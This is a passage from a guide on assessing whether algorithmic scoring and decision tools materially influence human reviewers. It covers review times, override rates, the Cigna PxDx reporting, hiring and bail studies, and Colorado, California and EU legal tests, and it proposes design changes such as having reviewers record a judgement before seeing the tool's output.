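| Understanding | Ask reviewers what the output measures, what it leaves out and when it fails | They know what the colours mean but not what goes into the score |
| No defaulting | Overrides in each direction; responses to test files with wrong outputs | All overrides go against the affected person |
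| Reasons of their own | Ask a new reader to match written reasons to files | The reader can't tell which file a reason belongs to |
| Protection | Appraisals, targets and later assignments of frequent overriders | Frequent overriders get worse ratings for disagreeing |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but an experienced reviewer looking for five facts needs less. The assessor should time several experienced staff on sample files with the system's output hidden, then compare the results with the logged review times. A file left open during lunch will inflate the logged time, and a reviewer who read the file the day before may appear to have decided in seconds.

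The best-known example of implausibly short reviews is Cigna's denial of claims in batches. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through the PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

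Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx doesn't use AI and compares billing codes with diagnoses to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the check happens after treatment, so a denial doesn't withhold care. Whether PxDx uses AI doesn't affect how much it influences decisions, since a simple code match can determine an outcome as fully as a neural network. The timing does affect the harm from a denial, though a patient may still have to pay the bill.

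A low average review time can also include some real reviews. If doctors had spent 100 seconds each on 1% of the claims and a fifth of a second each on the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. They would have briefly read about 3,000 claims, but could not have read the other 297,000. An assessor should therefore ask for the time spent on each case.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. A central question is whether a health plan that promises a decision by a medical director allows denials of this kind. The judge assessed the patients' allegations, not the evidence, and the court may have issued later orders.

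Overrides need to be counted separately for each direction. Suppose a tool recommends paying 800 benefit claims and refusing 200, and officers override it 40 times. If all 40 overrides turn payments into refusals, the officers have followed every recommendation to refuse. The 4% override rate would be evidence that they think about the recommended payments, but not that they think about the 200 recommended refusals.

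The August draft treated an override that fully reverses the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is reasonable for a single case, but the number of reversals is a poor target for an office. Staff could reverse a few decisions at random to improve their figures, and a careful reviewer who finds the output correct would have no reversal to show.

Written reasons are useful only if they are the reviewer's own. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment that the master's student Kerry Thornhill filed in Colorado, distinguishes the factors that produced an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. For example, "employment information" only names a type of data, while "four recorded months of relevant experience against a twelve-month criterion" is a reason that an applicant can check and dispute. But a language model can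 now write a specific reason from the file in seconds, so the assessor should also find out who or what drafted the text, and when.

Decision files rarely contain evidence that reviewers were pressured to follow the tool. A reviewer may have full authority on paper but work for a manager who questions every departure from the tool. The assessor can compare how managers treated reviewers with high and low override rates who handled similar cases. Poor ratings for reviewers who often override the tool don't show retaliation on their own, because those reviewers may also be less accurate.

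### Whether reviewers can correct the tool

Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to do what the law expects. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight that such policies require. On this view, the policies do harm because they legitimize faulty tools and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny.

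Evidence from hiring supports the view that people often correct a system's advice badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. With the test in place, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had hires who left sooner. The overrides weren't random, so some of these managers may have faced harder conditions, and length of service is only one measure of a good hire. But where the researchers had productivity data, they found no sign that higher productivity made up for the shorter stays.

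Later work on bail found a similar average, with more variation among judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

These results agree with Green's premise, but an employer could conclude from them that managers should override less, while Green concludes that nobody should treat the managers' presence as a safeguard. The hiring evidence is stronger for routine cases, where a test has plenty of relevant data, than for unusual ones. A recruiter who is worse than the tool on average may still be the only person who can see that it failed to read a certificate. The Allegheny County call screeners, who were less likely to follow mistaken scores, had information that the tool lacked.

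A low override rate may therefore be sensible if the tool is good. But an organisation that defends its low rate by saying the tool is good is admitting that it relies on the tool's output.

### Weighing the indicators

A few indicators can establish influence without much help. Most only show where to look.

| Indicator | Weight | What can rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The office refuses people whose files nobody opened | Usually enough alone | A documented rule, applied to everyone, that settled the case without the output |
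| The software removes an option that officials could otherwise choose | Enough for people who would have had a real chance of that option | A change in the law that removed the option anyway |
| Outcomes differ when the output is randomly shown or hidden | Enough for the kind of case tested | A flaw in the test, or a different version or workload since |
| Outcomes jump at a cut-off | Strong, but needs a check on what else changes there | A different form, official or rule applies from the same point |
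| The result is pre-selected, or overriding it is costly | Needs support from logs or a comparison | Staff change the result just as often without the pre-selection or the extra cost |
| Decisions usually agree with the output | Weak alone | Agreement is as high when the output is hidden |
| A label or colour is on the screen | Weak alone | Staff decided before they saw it |

Officials may still be able to choose an option that a tool doesn't recommend, unless it is also missing from their own menu. ICE's officers could still release people after the tool stopped recommending release, so further evidence was needed to show that the change affected their decisions. Hausman provided it by comparing decisions before and after the change. If the officers' own screen had offered no way to release anyone, the design alone would have been enough to establish the effect on people they would otherwise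 have released.

Indicators shouldn't be weighed by counting them, because several may reflect the same evidence. In the hiring case, the sort order, the label and the pre-selected "reject" all come from one score. A randomised test that finds an effect is stronger evidence than all three together. Rebuttal evidence also has to address the specific indicator. A training certificate doesn't rebut a log showing that nobody opened the file. If a randomised test shows that the label changed who got an interview, proof of careful reading doesn't rebut that result.

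When missing records prevent the assessor from determining whether the system influenced decisions, the factual finding should be "not determined" rather than "influence found" or "no influence found". For example, if an employer deleted its access logs, the assessor may be unable to tell whether recruiters read anything. The legal result may still go against the employer, because Colorado's presumption requires it to produce the evidence.

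### A finding on the hiring case

The register left several facts open. Suppose that the logs now show the following:

- The 150 opened files were the 150 with the highest scores.
- Recruiters confirmed the other 850 rejections in 17 batches of 50, most of them in under 20 seconds.
- Of those 850 applicants, 100 had answered that they lacked a licence the job requires by law. The employer has always rejected such applicants and has a written rule that says so.
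- Recruiters typically spent six minutes on each opened file, and most of their reasons cite facts found only there. They saw the score, label and summary first.

| Test | 850 unread applications | 150 opened applications |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Standard 1 (not adopted) | Influence for 750; the licence rule rebuts it for 100 | Influence likely where the decision matched the output |
| Colorado, adopted rules, following Standard 2 | The same | The employer can probably rebut the presumption |
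| California | Covered, because there was no human involvement | Not covered, if the recruiters understood the score and could depart from it |
| EU AI Act exemption | Unavailable, because the tool profiles people | Unavailable, for the same reason |

The ranking clearly left the 750 unread applicants with a licence no chance of having their files read. If recruiters had opened 150 of the 900 licensed applicants' files in an arbitrary order, each applicant would have had a one-in-six chance. Losing that chance doesn't establish that any particular applicant would have got a job.

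At 50 applicants in 20 seconds, the recruiters had 0.4 seconds for each three-line summary, so the employer could not credibly claim that they read the summaries before confirming the rejections. Arguing that nobody "reviewed" the scores would not help the employer either. That might avoid the presumption, which, as Staney quotes the adopted rule, applies to an output "reviewed by the Deployer", meaning the employer. But if no person considered the score, the software alone determined whose file stayed closed, which meets the Act's own definition of material influence without any presumption.

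The licence rule would have excluded the other 100 applicants whatever their score, so their rejections don't show that the score influenced decisions. California's rules could still cover those rejections if software applied the licence rule, since nobody reviewed these applications either. Even then, the employer may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must normally offer one or the other, but not where it uses the tool solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A score that also predicted how long someone would stay might not qualify for this exception.

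The opened files are harder to judge. If the label "possible" lowered invitations by 12 percentage points in the test, as in the earlier example, it influenced recruiters who were reading carefully. Under Standard 1, six minutes of reading wouldn't rebut that, because the recruiters recorded no view before they saw the label. Under the adopted rules, the employer can point to an independent review of substantial information by people with authority, expertise and time. The employer would have most difficulty showing that other information played a significantly larger role, since a 12-point effect is large relative to a 30% invitation rate. A careful review of each file would probably still be enough, but the employer should not present the legal result as proof that the label had no effect.

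Of the 150 applicants, 90 had no interview. Some of those 90 had a "strong" label, so rejecting them went against the system's output. The adopted version of the presumption apparently covers them, although the Colorado Department of Law's August version wouldn't have. The employer can still cite the mismatch between label and decision in rebuttal.

In August, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice between the standards would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the law. In this case the choice affects only the 150 opened files. For the 750, the score was the only information that played a part, so it can't be a minor factor under either standard.

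The employer also can't average the two groups, because carefully reviewing 15% of the applications doesn't mean the rest were reviewed. The AI Act applies to the tool as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish between the groups.

### What to write down

A finding should let another assessor repeat the work and reach their own view. It needs to state:

- the decision, the group of people and the dates it covers;
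- the software version, cut-offs, sort order and default settings at the time;
- what reviewers could see, what they opened and how long they took;
- the estimated effect with its margin of error, or the reason there is no estimate;
- the best evidence against the finding;
- the conclusion under each law separately, and the facts that remain unknown.

For reviews that people request, the August draft would have required a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence "available to the reviewer", the result and a written justification. The available evidence is easier to record than the evidence the reviewer used. Thornhill asked for records made at the time that show what the decision-maker considered. A log of opened documents partly meets this request, though it can't show that anyone read them.

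The affected person may need some of this record too. The August draft counted a person's final score or rank as personal data they could request. Crenshaw opposed a similar provision in October, arguing that disclosing scores could reveal how a proprietary model works or help fraudsters. That risk is greater for a fraud model that people can test repeatedly than for one applicant's hiring score. An applicant who can't see their score can still correct a wrong date on a CV, but can't tell whether they missed a cut-off by one point.

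### When to look again

Colorado's Act requires developers to notify organisations that use their tools about material updates, including changes to default settings that are likely to affect outputs or performance. An employer should treat such a notice as a reason to repeat at least the main checks. Developers can meet the duty through public release notes if they tell each customer directly that the notes exist, so someone at the employer has to read them.

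The notice won't cover changes that the employer makes itself. Moving the cut-off for "weak", adding a pre-selected answer, giving interviewers access to the score or cutting staff can all change the finding. For example, reading 150 files at six minutes each takes 15 hours. If a staff cut leaves the recruiters only ten hours for the next vacancy, they will stop at the 100th file, and the ranking will exclude another 50 people although the software is the same. A sharp change in override rates or reading times is also a reason to reassess, even if the cause is unknown.

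### Designs that lower the influence

The most direct change is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's output. The evidence suggests that this reduces the output's influence but has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who first had to record a provisional answer agreed with the tool less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

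In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted advice, including having them give their own answer first. In an experiment in which 199 people made choices about food, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An office that adopts one of these designs should expect complaints and check that staff aren't typing a placeholder to see the output sooner.

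Whether the loss of agreement is worth it depends on who is usually right. Suppose staff and tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and recording a judgement first cuts the switch rate from 60% to 40% for good and bad advice alike:

| Tool is right in | Harmful switches avoided | Useful switches lost | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 disagreements | 4 | 16 | −12 |
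| 30 of the 100 disagreements | 14 | 6 | +8 |

An office needs to know how accurate the tool is when reviewers disagree with it, because this can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. The office may still accept some loss of accuracy where the law requires an independent judgement or the affected person is entitled to one.

Other changes address influence that a first judgement can't reach. Recruiters who record a view only after opening a file will do nothing for the 750 applicants whose files stay closed. Options for the hiring case include:

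- **Reading a random sample of low-ranked files.** Thirty files would take three hours. If none deserved an interview, there could still be about 80 good applicants among the 850, so the employer should combine samples across vacancies.
- **Shuffling applicants with nearly equal scores.** This costs little accuracy if the score can't distinguish them, but people with much lower scores still go unread.
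- **Removing the pre-selected "reject".** The New York prescribing trial suggests that this could change decisions. The cost is a few extra clicks per case, and possibly more inconsistent decisions.
- **Requiring a short reason for every result**, and not only for overrides.

The field evidence doesn't show how these four changes would work together in a hiring office. The employer can first introduce them for randomly chosen vacancies, then compare those with the other vacancies on who gets an interview and how well the new hires do the job. If different people get interviews and the hires do the job equally well, the old ranking was keeping good applicants from interviews without improving the quality of hires. If the quality of hires falls, the employer has learned what the tool was contributing and has to decide how much of that influence it is willing to justify.
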